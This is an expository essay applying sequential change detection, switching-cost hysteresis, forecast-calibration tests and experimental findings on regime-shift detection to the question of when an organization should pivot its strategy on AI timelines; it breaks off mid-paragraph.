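The statistician E. S. Page proposed a solution to the problem of old evidence in 1954. The *cumulative sum test*, or CUSUM, resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + log-likelihood ratio)

It raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, which is 3.69 in the table. In this example, AI progress moves from the slow path to the fast one after the fourth quarter.

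| Quarter | Reading | Log-likelihood ratio | Plain running sum | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −2.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | −1.5 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −1.2 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 3.9 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm in the eighth quarter, when the plain sum has only just become positive. The reset works because the log-likelihood ratio is on average negative before the change and positive after it.

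*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a change too small to see in a plot of the data. The mean of the simulated data rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raised the alarm 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it would have reacted sooner, but at observation 112 it raised a *false alarm*, a report of a change that hasn't happened.

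An older method, the Shewhart chart, compares only the latest reading with a threshold, as a comparator does. For the progress index, a Shewhart chart that gives one false alarm per 40 quarters takes 5.9 quarters on average to detect a change, while a CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate takes about 4.5. With one false alarm per 400 quarters, the Shewhart chart takes 28 quarters and the CUSUM about 8.7. Accumulating evidence therefore becomes more valuable as false alarms become more costly. (The CUSUM figures use Siegmund's approximation.)

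### The trade-off between false alarms and delay

Lorden proved in 1971 that, as false alarms become very rare, the CUSUM's detection delay approaches the shortest that any procedure can achieve:

detection delay ≈ ln(mean time to false alarm) ÷ information per observation

The information per observation is the average log-likelihood ratio after the change, which is 0.5 per quarter for the progress index. If the organization accepts one false alarm per 40 quarters, the detection delay is ln 40 ÷ 0.5, or about 7.4 quarters.

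The delay in this result is an average over the readings after the change, but it assumes the worst possible timing of the change and the worst possible readings before it. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes George Moustakides's interpretation, in which an adversary watches the data and picks the worst moment for the change. In 1986 Moustakides proved that, for any false-alarm rate, a CUSUM whose threshold gives exactly that rate is exactly optimal by this standard. Both proofs assume independent observations whose distributions before and after the change are known.

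Lorden's formula is only a rough guide when false alarms are as frequent as one per 40 quarters. A threshold of ln 40, or 3.69, guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least 40 quarters. For the progress index, the actual mean is about 245 quarters, and the delay is 7.7 quarters. Lowering the threshold to about 2.0 gives one false alarm per 40 quarters and cuts the delay to the 4.5 quarters mentioned above.

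The formula is better at predicting how the delay changes. It implies that making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln 10 ÷ 0.5, or 4.6 quarters, and the actual increase is about 4.2. Weaker evidence lengthens the delay far more. If the fast path raised the index by only half a standard deviation, each quarter would provide one-fourth as much information, and the 7.4 quarters would become 29.5, more than seven years.

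A delay of 7.4 quarters is a serious problem for an organization that needs to respond quickly. If advanced AI arrived three years after the change, nearly two of those years would pass before anyone started rehiring. The organization could shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms, but finding better evidence would help more, because doubling the information per quarter would halve the delay.

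### Shiryaev's Bayesian procedure

The CUSUM needs no opinion about when the change is likely to happen. Albert Shiryaev's procedure starts with one, such as a 2.5% chance of a change each quarter, and tracks the probability that the change has already happened. Each quarter has two steps:

1. The organization adds the chance that the change has just happened. A probability of 20% becomes 20% + 2.5% × 80%, or 22%.
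2. It multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of the new reading. A reading of 1.3 multiplies them by 2.23 and raises the probability to 39%.

The procedure raises an alarm when the probability that a change has occurred reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, the chance that the alarm is false is at most 5%. Shiryaev proved that this kind of rule has the smallest average delay for a given probability of false alarm, if the observations are independent and the chance of a change is the same in each period.

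Veeravalli and Banerjee report simulations of this procedure for the same shift in the mean, from 0 to 1, with a 1% chance of a change at each step. The average delay was 8.9 observations when the probability of a false alarm was 5.9%, 13.9 when it was 0.56%, and 18.6 when it was 0.056%. Each tenfold reduction in false alarms added about five observations to the delay. The first-order formula for this procedure predicts a delay of only 5.6 observations in the 5.9% case, and Veeravalli and Banerjee warn that the formula can be inaccurate unless false alarms are very rare.

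One advantage of Shiryaev's procedure for a pivot rule is that its threshold applies to a probability, and forecasters already publish probabilities. But the procedure would use the probability that AI progress has moved to a faster path. A published probability that advanced AI arrives within five years doesn't measure this, so an organization would need to ask forecasters for it directly.

The procedure can also reduce the amount of evidence collected. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a version with a second, lower threshold. While the probability is below it, nobody collects data, but the probability still rises because a change may have happened unobserved. For example, if the lower threshold is 20%, the probability is 10%, and the chance of a change is 2.5% a quarter, the organization can skip five quarters before looking again. For moderate false-alarm rates, the delay in detecting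 a change stayed within 10% of the original procedure's even when the number of observations before the change fell by more than half.

### Two CUSUMs as a reversible rule

A CUSUM ends with an alarm, but an organization that has pivoted also needs to know when to pivot back, so it can use two CUSUMs. While it does long-timeline work, it runs the first to detect a move to the fast path. When the first reaches its threshold, the organization pivots and starts the second from zero. To detect a move back to the slow path, the second adds up the same log-likelihood ratios with their signs reversed.

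Suppose the readings after the alarm in the eighth quarter are 0.9, 1.4, −0.3, 0.1, −0.8 and −1.2. The new CUSUM stays at zero for two quarters, then rises to 0.8, 1.2, 2.5 and 4.2. The last value exceeds the threshold of 3.69, so the organization returns to long-timeline work six quarters after the alarm.

If switching requires the same amount of evidence in either direction, this is equivalent to a two-threshold rule on a single running sum of evidence for the fast path. The organization pivots to short-timeline work when the sum reaches 3.69 and back when it reaches 0. The sum can't go beyond these thresholds, so old evidence can't pile up and delay the next switch. An organization that could easily reverse a pivot might require less evidence for going back.

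The thresholds determine how much time the organization spends on the wrong strategy. If AI progress stays on the slow path, a pair of CUSUMs with thresholds of 3.69 causes a needless pivot about every 245 quarters and takes about 7.7 quarters to reverse it, so the organization is on the wrong strategy 3% of the time. With thresholds of 2.0, a needless pivot comes about 40 quarters after each return to long-timeline work and lasts about 4.5 quarters, so the organization is on the wrong strategy 10% of the time, but it responds to a real change about 3 quarters sooner.

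The theorems of Lorden and Moustakides cover a single change, after which the procedure ends, and they include no penalty for switching back and forth. They therefore don't show that such a pair is the best reversible rule.

### Tracking a state that can change back

When the truth can change repeatedly, old evidence gradually goes out of date. *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments* (2015) finds that ideal observers discount old evidence at a rate that depends on how often the truth changes. Suppose AI progress switches between the slow and fast paths once every four years on average, in either direction. Someone who is 90% sure of the current path and then gets no news for a year should be only 74% sure. Even someone who is certain today can't be more than 94% sure which path AI progress will be on three months from now. The reset in a CUSUM is a cruder way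 of keeping old evidence from counting too much.

This calculation needs the rate of change, which nobody knows for AI progress. *Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments* (2016) studies observers who have to learn the rate as they go. An ideal observer has to track more and more quantities as observations come in, so the paper develops simpler approximations. An organization that has seen only one or two changes could estimate the rate only very roughly.

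In *Sequential tracking of an unobservable two-state Markov process under Brownian noise*, Muravlev, Urusov and Zhitlukhin (2019) proved that the best policy for tracking a certain kind of hidden state is a two-threshold rule on the probability of each state. The hidden state flips back and forth at a known average rate, and an observer sees it only through continuous noise. The observer is penalized for all the time spent on the wrong state and for each switch, with future penalties discounted.

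Their numerical example happens to match the progress index if the unit of time is a year. The state flips every four years on average, the evidence provides 0.5 units of information a quarter, and the discount rate is 25% a year. One switch is as bad as spending three months on the wrong strategy. The best rule is then to switch to short-timeline work when the probability of the fast path reaches 82%, and back when it falls to 18%.

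These thresholds are far apart even though the penalty for switching is fairly small. If the organization had to choose permanently, switching would already be worthwhile at 59%. But it can wait for more evidence, which avoids many switches that it would soon have to reverse.

If the loss from switching is above a certain limit, the organization should never switch. Muravlev and colleagues show that this limit is 1 ÷ (2 × flip rate + discount rate), which in the example equals 1.33 years on the wrong strategy. Even an organization certain that the state had changed would gain no more than this by switching for good, because the state may soon flip back and later gains count for less.

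*Two switching multiple disorder problems for Brownian motions* (2010) also derives optimal switching boundaries for a hidden state that changes repeatedly. In *Sequential Tracking of a Hidden Markov Chain Using Point Process Observations*, Bayraktar and Ludkovski (2007) study evidence that arrives as separate events. Such evidence resembles a series of AI model releases more closely than continuous noise does. They attribute the hysteresis in the best policy to the cost of switching.

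In Muravlev and colleagues' model, the whole gap between the 18% and 82% thresholds comes from the cost of switching. Noise alone gives no reason for a gap, because a correctly calculated probability already allows for the noise in the evidence. If switching had no cost, the organization should follow whichever path was more probable, with a single threshold at 50%, however often that made it switch.

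## Switching costs: why a gap is useful even when the signal has no error

Economists found a similar gap when they asked why firms are slow to enter profitable markets and slow to leave unprofitable ones. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm that knows today's price exactly but not future prices, and that pays one cost to start production and another to stop. The paper shows that such a firm should start only when the price is well above break-even and stop only when it is well below.

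Suppose a product costs $100 a unit to make. Starting production costs $200 for each unit of yearly output, stopping costs $40, and the interest rate is 5%. The interest on the starting cost is $10 a year, so the firm would break even by entering if the price stayed at $110 forever. The interest on the stopping cost is $2 a year, so a firm already in business would break even by leaving if the price stayed at $98 forever. Dixit proved that the entry threshold is above $110 and the exit threshold is below $98. If the price follows a random walk with a volatility of $10 a year, the best thresholds are about $133 for entry and $75 for exit.

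At a price of $111, a firm that waits three months gives up $2.75 of profit and saves $2.50 in interest, so waiting costs it 25 cents, but it avoids wasting $200 if the price soon falls. The same reasoning keeps a firm in business at a loss, because if it left and the price recovered, it would have to pay the $200 again. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, treats the idle firm and the active firm as options on each other, like the right to buy a share at a fixed price. He notes that real firms wait for prices substantially above their average cost before investing, and accept long periods of operating losses before leaving.

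### Deriving the width of the gap

The simplest case has two strategies, A and B. Let *x* be the extra output per year from following B instead of A, measured in years of the organization's normal output. If *x* is 0.5, a year on B produces half a normal year's output more than a year on A. The organization always knows *x* exactly, but *x* follows a random walk with no drift and a variance of *s*² per year. Each switch loses *k* years of normal output, and there is no discounting. By symmetry, the organization should switch to B when *x* rises to some level *h* and back to A when it falls to −*h*. The gap between these thresholds is 2*h*, and *h* is the half-gap.

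Let *D*(*x*) be how much better off the organization is if it is already on B than if it is on A, assuming it makes the best possible switches from then on. Three conditions determine *h*:

1. Between the thresholds, being on B earns an extra *x* per year, so the remaining benefit *D* must fall at the rate *x* on average. For a random walk, the average rate of change of *D* is (*s*²/2)*D*″, so (*s*²/2)*D*″ = −*x*. The symmetric solution is *D* = *cx* − *x*³/(3*s*²), where *c* is still unknown.
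2. At *h*, the organization is indifferent between staying on A and paying *k* to move to B, so *D*(*h*) = *k*. Economists call this *value matching*.
3. *D* can never exceed *k*, because an organization on A can always pay *k* and move. The curve therefore touches *k* at *h* without crossing it, so it must be flat there, and *D*′(*h*) = 0. This is *smooth pasting*, and it gives *c* = *h*²/*s*².

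Putting this value of *c* into the second condition gives *h*³/*s*² − *h*³/(3*s*²) = *k*, or

*h*³ = 3*ks*²/2

With *s* = 1 and *k* = 0.1, which is about five weeks of output, *h* is about 0.53. With *k* = 0.8, or nearly ten months of output, *h* is about 1.06. Because the gap scales with the cube root of the cost, a cost eight times larger only doubles the gap, and a cost a thousand times smaller still leaves a gap a tenth as wide.

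Discounting at 5% a year raises the larger half-gap only slightly, from 1.06 to 1.08. An organization that expected today's advantage to last forever would switch at an advantage of just 0.04, which is one year's interest on a switching cost of 0.8.

The formula also follows from a direct trade-off. Widening the gap reduces the number of switches in inverse proportion to its width, but increases the time spent on the worse strategy. The average loss from that time between one switch and the next is *h*³/(3*s*²). Adding this loss to *k*, dividing by the gap, and minimizing the result gives the same *h*. At the best gap, the organization loses half as much from waiting as from switching. If its losses from waiting have consistently been more than half its losses from switching over many switches, its gap is probably too wide.

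Moderate mistakes in the width of the gap add little to total losses. An organization that overestimates its switching cost by a factor of two will make its gap 26% too wide, which raises its total losses by about 6%. A gap twice the right width raises them by 67%, and one half the right width by 42%. Rough estimates of the switching cost are therefore good enough, which helps because few organizations could say whether a pivot loses them three months of output or five.

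To turn *h* into thresholds on a forecast, suppose the two strategies are equally good when the chance of advanced AI within five years is 50%, and each percentage point above this adds 0.02 to *x*. Suppose also that a pivot loses three months of output and that the probability has a volatility of 15 points a year, so *s* is 0.3. Then *h* is 0.32, or about 16 points, and the organization should pivot at about 66% and back at about 34%. These thresholds are approximate because a probability, unlike a random walk, can't go below 0% or above 100%.

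### The same law in pricing and trading

More realistic versions of the problem usually have to be solved by computer. Dixit (1991), in *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis*, developed explicit approximations for two of them, investment and price-setting by a firm that pays a "menu cost" whenever it changes its prices. The approximations helped explain why even a slightly irreversible decision produces substantial hysteresis.

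In a simple menu-cost problem, the loss from a wrong price grows with the square of the error, and the firm can reset the price to the right level. The error that the firm should tolerate then grows with the fourth root of the cost of changing the price, instead of the cube root, so a cost 16 times larger only doubles the tolerable error. An organization that can move its plan to any date, instead of choosing between two strategies, is closer to this case.

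Traders face a similar problem when the ideal size of their holding changes constantly and every trade costs money. Martin and Schöneborn (2011), in *Mean Reversion Pays, but Costs*, studied an asset whose price tends to return to an average level. The trader leaves a holding alone while the price stays inside a buffer, and trades only to the edge of the buffer when the price moves outside it. For small costs, half the width of the buffer is

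(3σ²ε/2*b*)^(1/3)

where σ is the volatility of the price, ε is the average cost of buying or selling one unit, and *b* is the speed at which the price returns to its average. The cube root and the factor of 3/2 match the formula for *h*. Martin and Schöneborn note that earlier work on balancing a portfolio and on hedging options also found a cube root. They assumed that the best strategy has this form and did not prove that nothing else could do better.

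Two of their other results carry over to the simple pivot problem. The loss caused by switching costs grows as the two-thirds power of the cost, so a cost eight times larger causes four times the loss. The gap depends only on the average of the costs in the two directions. If a pivot to short-timeline work costs 0.15 and a pivot back costs 0.05, the gap is the same as when both cost 0.1. Over a long period the organization pivots about equally often in each direction, so only the average cost matters. This reasoning fails for an organization that expects to pivot only once.

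### When the advantage fades or switching never pays

If the advantage follows a random walk, its value today is the best guess of its value next year. If it tends to fade instead, switching is worth less. Suppose half of any advantage disappears each year on average. An advantage of *x* today then adds up to only about 1.44*x* over all future years, so a pivot with a switching cost of 0.8 produces a net loss unless *x* is above 0.55. The value of waiting raises that threshold further.

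*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* finds that, across a broad class of price processes, the gap tends to widen as the cost of entry rises, but the effect of volatility depends on the process. When shocks last longer, well-established firms are more likely to leave because they have less reason to expect a bad period to end soon.

Xia and Yao (2026), in *Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process*, worked out when two thresholds are best for a signal that returns to an average level. Their example is a company that can advertise at low or high intensity. Its revenue is proportional to customers' goodwill, or zero when goodwill is negative. Goodwill fluctuates randomly around an average level. High intensity raises that level but costs more to run, and each change of intensity has a fixed cost.

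The answer depends on how much more the company would earn by staying at high intensity forever than by staying at low intensity forever. This difference is smallest when goodwill is very low and largest when it is very high. Suppose that one unit of goodwill earns 1 a year, high intensity raises the average level of goodwill by 0.5 and costs an extra 0.2 a year, goodwill moves toward its average at a rate of 1 a year, and the discount rate is 10%. The difference then ranges from −2 to about 2.5. The table applies Xia and Yao's theorem to these numbers.

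| Cost of switching up | Cost of switching down | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Two thresholds, with switches in both directions |
| 3 | 3 | Never switch |
| 3 | 1 | Switch down once if goodwill falls far enough, and never switch up |
| 1 | 3 | Switch up once if goodwill rises far enough, and never switch down |

Two thresholds are best only if a permanent switch in each direction could pay for itself under the most favorable conditions. If neither switch could, the company should keep the intensity it started with. If only one could, the best threshold still lies beyond the point at which an immediate, permanent switch would be profitable, because waiting has value here too. In a fifth case, high intensity is so expensive to run that the company should choose low intensity immediately and permanently.

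The comparison with AI safety organizations is loose, because the company's choice changes the signal it is watching. But an organization can run the same check before it writes a pivot rule. Suppose that pivoting to short-timeline work would mean closing a four-year training program whose teachers and partners would be very hard to win back. If no plausible forecast could justify rebuilding the program, the lower threshold is useless and the pivot is a one-way decision, so the organization should demand stronger evidence before making it.

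An extremely wide gap is a sign that switching may not be worthwhile at all. *Universal trading under proportional transaction costs* (2016) describes trading strategies that become effectively inoperable at high transaction costs, because their buffers grow so wide that the strategies hold the same position for months or years.

Switching costs usually make a firm slow to leave, but research projects can be an exception. *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) models a firm that invests in a project with unpredictable results. The firm waits past the break-even point before investing, as in Dixit's model, but may abandon the project before profitability falls to the usual exit point. An organization should therefore not assume that it needs a long run of poor results before closing a research program.

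### A calibrated forecast has no noise to filter

None of these gaps depends on errors in the signal, and neither does the gap in Muravlev and colleagues' model of a hidden state. The noise argument that justifies a Schmitt trigger's gap fails altogether for a well-made forecast.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, 60% of the events they give a 60% probability happen. If each new forecast also takes account of all the earlier ones, the sequence is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected future value always equals its present value. This property limits how often a probability can climb from 35% to 60%. In *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, Wilkinson (2026) proves that a strong form of calibration is equivalent to the martingale property and proposes a statistical test for it.

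If the true voltage is 1.6 V and a noisy voltmeter shows 1.85 V, the next reading will probably be lower. Unlike the meter's readings, a calibrated forecast is a martingale, so if it is 66% now, its expected next value is also 66%. An organization that delays a pivot because it thinks the forecast will soon fall back to 50% is claiming to have a better forecast, and should use 50% now. Otherwise the delay filters out no noise, and only the cost of switching can justify it.

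Future movement still matters because it determines how valuable waiting is. Under the cube-root formula, if volatility falls to an eighth, the gap shrinks to a quarter. *Terminate deliberation based on resilience, not certainty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar conclusion about personal decisions. Someone who is 60% sure about going to medical school, and expects a year's thought to change that figure by about 20 points, has roughly a 30% chance of changing their mind and may do well to wait. If a year later they are 58% sure but expect another year to change that by only 5 points, the chance is about 6%, and they should decide, even though they are less certain than before.

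### Testing whether forecasts move too much

The reply to this objection is that real forecasters may not be calibrated. Most people can't check long-range AI forecasts against outcomes because the outcomes are years away. But *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) introduces a test that needs only the forecasts.

The test compares *movement*, the sum of the squared changes in a probability *p*, with the fall in *uncertainty*, defined as *p*(1 − *p*). Uncertainty is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a forecaster who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty over any period.

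Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16.

- If the first toss is tails, which happens half the time, the probability falls to 0% and stays there. The movement is 0.25², or 1/16.
- If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50%, and the second toss takes it to 0% or 100%. The movement is 0.25² + 0.5², or 5/16.

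The average movement is 3/16, exactly the initial uncertainty. Now suppose an AI forecaster goes from 35% to 60% and back to 35%, twice. The movement is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, but the uncertainty hasn't fallen. A forecaster who keeps changing their mind this much in the long run without becoming more certain is overreacting to the evidence.

A single forecaster's record is usually too short to prove this. Augenblick and Rabin show that, for a probability that starts at 50%, total movement above 2.69 is enough to reject correct updating at the 5% level, but reaching that total would take more than 40 swings of 25 points. They therefore recommend pooling many forecasts, and suggest a total movement of at least 3 before relying on the usual statistical approximations. If 20 forecasters each revised a probability by 10 points every quarter, they would need almost four years to reach 3. They would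 probably also react to much of the same news, so their revisions would provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

The test is more seriously limited for forecasts of dates. These can move by any amount and still be reasonable if the possible dates are far enough apart, so we also need to know the forecaster's variance. For example, suppose a forecast starts with a standard deviation of six years, so a variance of 36. If its mean moves by 1.5 years every quarter, the squared movements add up to 9 a year. After four years they total 36, which equals the initial variance, so a forecaster who updates correctly should, on average, have no uncertainty left. But this rule applies to the mean, and AI forecasters usually publish a median. A series of probabilities for one fixed date is much easier to test.

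Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 593,218 probability estimates by about 3,400 volunteers, who forecast 291 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half, which suggests that excess movement is a personal trait. An algorithm that predicts baseball games moved 7% too little, and prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much.

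If AI forecasters resemble these volunteers, the noise argument for a gap still holds but is weaker, because 20% excess movement means that only a sixth of the total is excess. A calibrated forecaster would show the other five-sixths. AI forecasters may be worse, since they rarely get feedback on long-range questions, but there is no comparable measurement for them. Passing the test would also not show that they were right, since someone who updated correctly on a false model of AI progress could pass.

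When a forecast moves more than it should, correcting the forecast is better than widening the gap. In *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, Foster and Stine (2021) developed a filter that brings the volatility of a sequence of forecasts closer to what it should be and guarantees a smaller mean squared error. They tried it on models that predict the winners of professional basketball games.

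Suppose a quarter of each revision a forecaster makes has usually disappeared at the next update. If the forecast jumps from 48% to 68%, the organization should expect to lose 5 of those 20 points and use 63% instead. Under the rule with thresholds of 66% and 34%, it would not pivot. This correction deals with the error in the forecast, so the gap only has to cover the cost of switching.

A wider gap can also make some errors worse. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in laboratory experiments and in data from betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, a run of minor benchmark results will move their forecasts too far, and a wider gap will prevent some needless pivots. But after a real breakthrough, their forecasts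 will move too little, and the wider gap will delay the pivot further.

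## Laboratory experiments on how people detect change and switch

An organization could trust its staff, rather than these formulas, to notice when the evidence justifies changing strategy. Psychologists and economists have tested this kind of judgment in tasks simple enough to calculate the best possible answer and compare people's answers with it.

### Judging whether something has changed

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, used two bins of colored balls, one mostly red and the other mostly blue. A computer started by drawing from the red bin. Before each draw, it had a fixed chance of moving to the blue bin, where it stayed for the rest of the trial. Participants knew the mix of colors in each bin and the chance of a move, and had to judge from the balls drawn whether the move had happened.

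How strongly the same draws indicate a move depends on the mix of balls in the bins and how often the computer moves between them. Suppose the first two balls are both blue. The probability that the computer has moved to the blue bin is 17% if the bins are split 60/40 and the chance of a move is 5% per draw, but 96% if the bins are split 90/10 and the chance of a move is 20%. Massey and Wu predicted that people would pay too much attention to the balls and too little to the conditions that produced them, which they called *system neglect*. People should then underreact most often when signals are precise and change is frequent, and overreact most often when signals are noisy and change is rare.

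In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago gave a probability after every ball. With the most precise signals and the most frequent changes, a blue ball should typically have raised their probability by 23 points, but it rose by only 12. With the noisiest signals and the rarest changes, it should have risen by 6 points but rose by 2. People underreacted in both cases, but by more points in the first. A second experiment, with 32 students, matched the sequences of balls so that the correct answer was nearly the same in every condition. The pattern remained, so random error can't fully explain it.

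In the third experiment, 50 students bet on the color of the next ball instead of stating a probability. The best strategy is to bet on blue as soon as the blue bin is more likely than the red one. The students changed their bets on 16.1% of draws, while an ideal observer would have changed on 11.3%. With the noisiest signals and rarest changes, they first bet on blue when the probability of the blue bin averaged only 11%. Two blue balls at the start of a trial are enough to raise the probability to that level, but an ideal observer would have waited for seven in a row.

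With the most precise signals and most frequent changes, the students waited to switch until the probability averaged 90%. This number exaggerates how slow they were, because a single blue ball in that condition raises the probability from about 20% to about 75%, so nobody could have switched at exactly 50%.

So people mostly reacted too slowly when they stated probabilities and too quickly when they placed bets. Massey and Wu suggest that people who state probabilities start from their last answer and adjust it too little, while a bet allows no small adjustments. If boards behave the same way, one that votes each quarter on whether to pivot will change its mind too often. It might do better to agree on a probability first and then compare it with a threshold.

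### Whether practice helps

In those experiments the conditions changed from trial to trial, so people had little chance to learn any of them. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) kept each of 240 students in a single condition for 20 trials and told them after every trial when the move had happened. The table compares average earnings in all four experiments with those of an ideal observer.

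| Experiment | People | Task | Average earnings | Ideal observer | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massey and Wu, first | 40 | State a probability | $11.62 | $14.23 | 18% |
| Massey and Wu, second | 32 | State a probability | $7.70 | $10.16 | 24% |
| Massey and Wu, third | 50 | Bet on the next ball | $10.62 | $11.20 | 5% |
| Li and colleagues | 240 | State a probability | $11.05 | $12.95 | 15% |

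The shortfalls look small partly because the tasks paid well even for uninformed answers. In the 2025 experiment, someone who answered 50% every time would have earned $8.00. The students earned only 62% of what good judgment could have added to that amount.

The students improved little over the 20 trials. Slightly more than half did better over time, which could easily be chance, and the clearest improvement came in some of the conditions with 90/10 bins. Li and colleagues attribute much of the difference between conditions to how consistent the feedback was. With precise signals, a response that works in one trial usually works in the next, but with noisier signals students can learn the wrong lesson from a trial. In one such trial, the best response in hindsight was to raise the probability by 38 points for every blue ball and by 20 points for every red one. In other trials under the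 same conditions, this response would have earned anything from a loss of 64 cents to a gain of 77 cents. An organization that changes strategy once and sees it turn out well has similarly unreliable feedback.

In the same paper, Li and colleagues got more encouraging results from a simple written rule, which adds a fixed number of points to the probability after a blue ball and changes it by another fixed number after a red one. With the best numbers for each condition, the rule's estimates typically differed from the ideal probabilities by 3 to 9 points. But the best numbers depended heavily on the condition. The best step after a blue ball was 5 points with the noisiest signals and rarest changes, and 58 points with the clearest signals and most frequent changes. In the first of these conditions, the best version of the rule would have earned about $15, while one that added 30 points for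 blue and subtracted 20 for red would have earned less than $11. A crude rule can therefore do well, but only if its writer knows how noisy the signal is and how often things change.

Experiments with other tasks have produced similar results. In *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, people forecast the next value of a series of numbers. They overreacted to their own errors when the series was stable and underreacted when it was unstable, and these mistakes did more harm in the stable case. *Decision Making Under Impending Regime Shifts* extends the work to pricing decisions, where people's attitudes to risk also matter.

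### Which condition AI evidence resembles

Each quarterly reading of the progress index from the discussion of sequential tests provides 0.5 units of information, about as much as one ball from bins split 75/25. If AI progress changes pace every four years on average, the chance of a change is about 6% a quarter. This puts the index near the middle of the conditions that Li and colleagues tested. With 75/25 bins, their students showed some of the worst overreaction when the chance of a change was 2% and some of the worst underreaction when it was 20%.

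Real evidence about AI timelines is probably noisier than the index, because benchmarks and definitions change and a new model can do well on one test and poorly on a similar one. If changes of pace are also rare, people who follow AI news probably tend to overreact.

The argument for the opposite condition, in which people respond too slowly, is that some results are hard to explain if AI progress is on a slow path, and that its pace may change more often than once every four years. Each argument could be right about different news, as Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler's results on weak and strong evidence suggest. Nobody has a long enough record of AI progress to settle how often its pace changes, so an organization can't use these experiments to predict which way its staff will err.

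### Learning how often things change

*Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (Glaze, Kable and Gold, 2015) reported a more favorable result. On each trial, 48 volunteers saw a star appear on a screen and chose which of two triangles it had come from. The source switched between the triangles at a rate that was constant within each block of trials but varied between blocks, from 5% to 95% per trial. Nobody told the volunteers these rates or when they would change.

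Glaze and colleagues used how heavily each volunteer relied on past stars to estimate the rate of switching that person seemed to assume. These estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.72. For 43 of the 48 volunteers, a model that let the assumed rate vary between blocks explained the choices better than one that kept it fixed.

In both sets of experiments, people adjusted to the rate of change, but imperfectly, so this result doesn't contradict system neglect. A correlation shows only that people assumed faster change where change was faster, and they could still have been wrong about how fast it was. The volunteers also faced a much wider range of rates than the 2% to 20% in the experiments with bins, which makes any adjustment easier to detect. They had the further advantage of making hundreds of choices, whereas an organization that gets four readings of an index a year would need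 a century to see 400 of them.

### Ignoring unreliable evidence

People also seem to apply a deadband to evidence. In two further experiments, each with 30 volunteers, participants saw a series of marbles, each a mix of light and dark patches, and judged whether the current bag held mostly light or mostly dark marbles. The bag changed from time to time. In the first experiment, the researchers made light and dark marbles so hard to tell apart that people misidentified one in five.

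The volunteers in that experiment identified the right bag 77% of the time, while an ideal observer with the same eyesight would have been right 87% of the time. They changed their answers on 14.6% of trials, close to the ideal observer's 14.1%. The best explanation was that they left their belief alone whenever a marble was too unclear. Random errors in their mental arithmetic could also explain the lower accuracy, but those errors should have made them change their answers on about 20% of trials. They discarded an estimated third of the marbles. In the second experiment, which varied the difficulty, they discarded 33% of the hardest marbles and 14% of the easiest.

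Discarding evidence made the answers more accurate. In simulations, the best threshold discarded 41% of the marbles and raised accuracy by 5.5%, and the volunteers' results suggested a gain of about 3%. People benefit from discarding evidence, though an ideal reasoner would not, because they can make a mistake each time they update, and an unclear marble provides too little information to be worth that risk.

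The simulations also included a bias toward repeating the previous answer, which is in effect a two-threshold rule on belief. This bias made the answers steadier but less accurate, because it delayed the response to real changes. The task had no switching costs, so the result fits the theory that only switching costs justify a gap between the two thresholds when the probability is estimated correctly.

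The closest equivalent for an organization would be to ignore a benchmark result it has reason to distrust, such as one from a test whose questions may have leaked into the training data. Ignoring all small pieces of evidence would be riskier, because many of them can add up to a strong case.

### Waiting too little and holding on too long

None of the tasks described so far made switching expensive. Economists have run experiments on decisions that are costly to reverse, where the best policy is to wait past the break-even point.

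In *Learning to wait* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2009), people chose when to pay a fixed cost for an investment whose value moved at random and which could vanish at any moment. They could invest only once per round. An earlier version, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, reports that 69 people each played 80 rounds. People invested at close to the right value when the best policy was to wait only a little past break-even. They invested too early when the best policy was to wait longer, but came close to the best threshold by the last 20 rounds. They learned both from losses after investing too soon and from chances that disappeared while they waited. The missed chances had a stronger effect on average, but their effect varied much more from person to person.

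People make the opposite mistake when they have to give something up. Musshoff, Odening and colleagues (2012), in *Inertia in disinvestment decisions*, asked 63 farmers in Germany when they would close a project. The project paid 1,000 points at first, and in each later period the payment rose or fell by a fixed amount with equal probability. Closing it paid 11,000 points, which would earn 1,100 points a period at the task's 10% interest rate.

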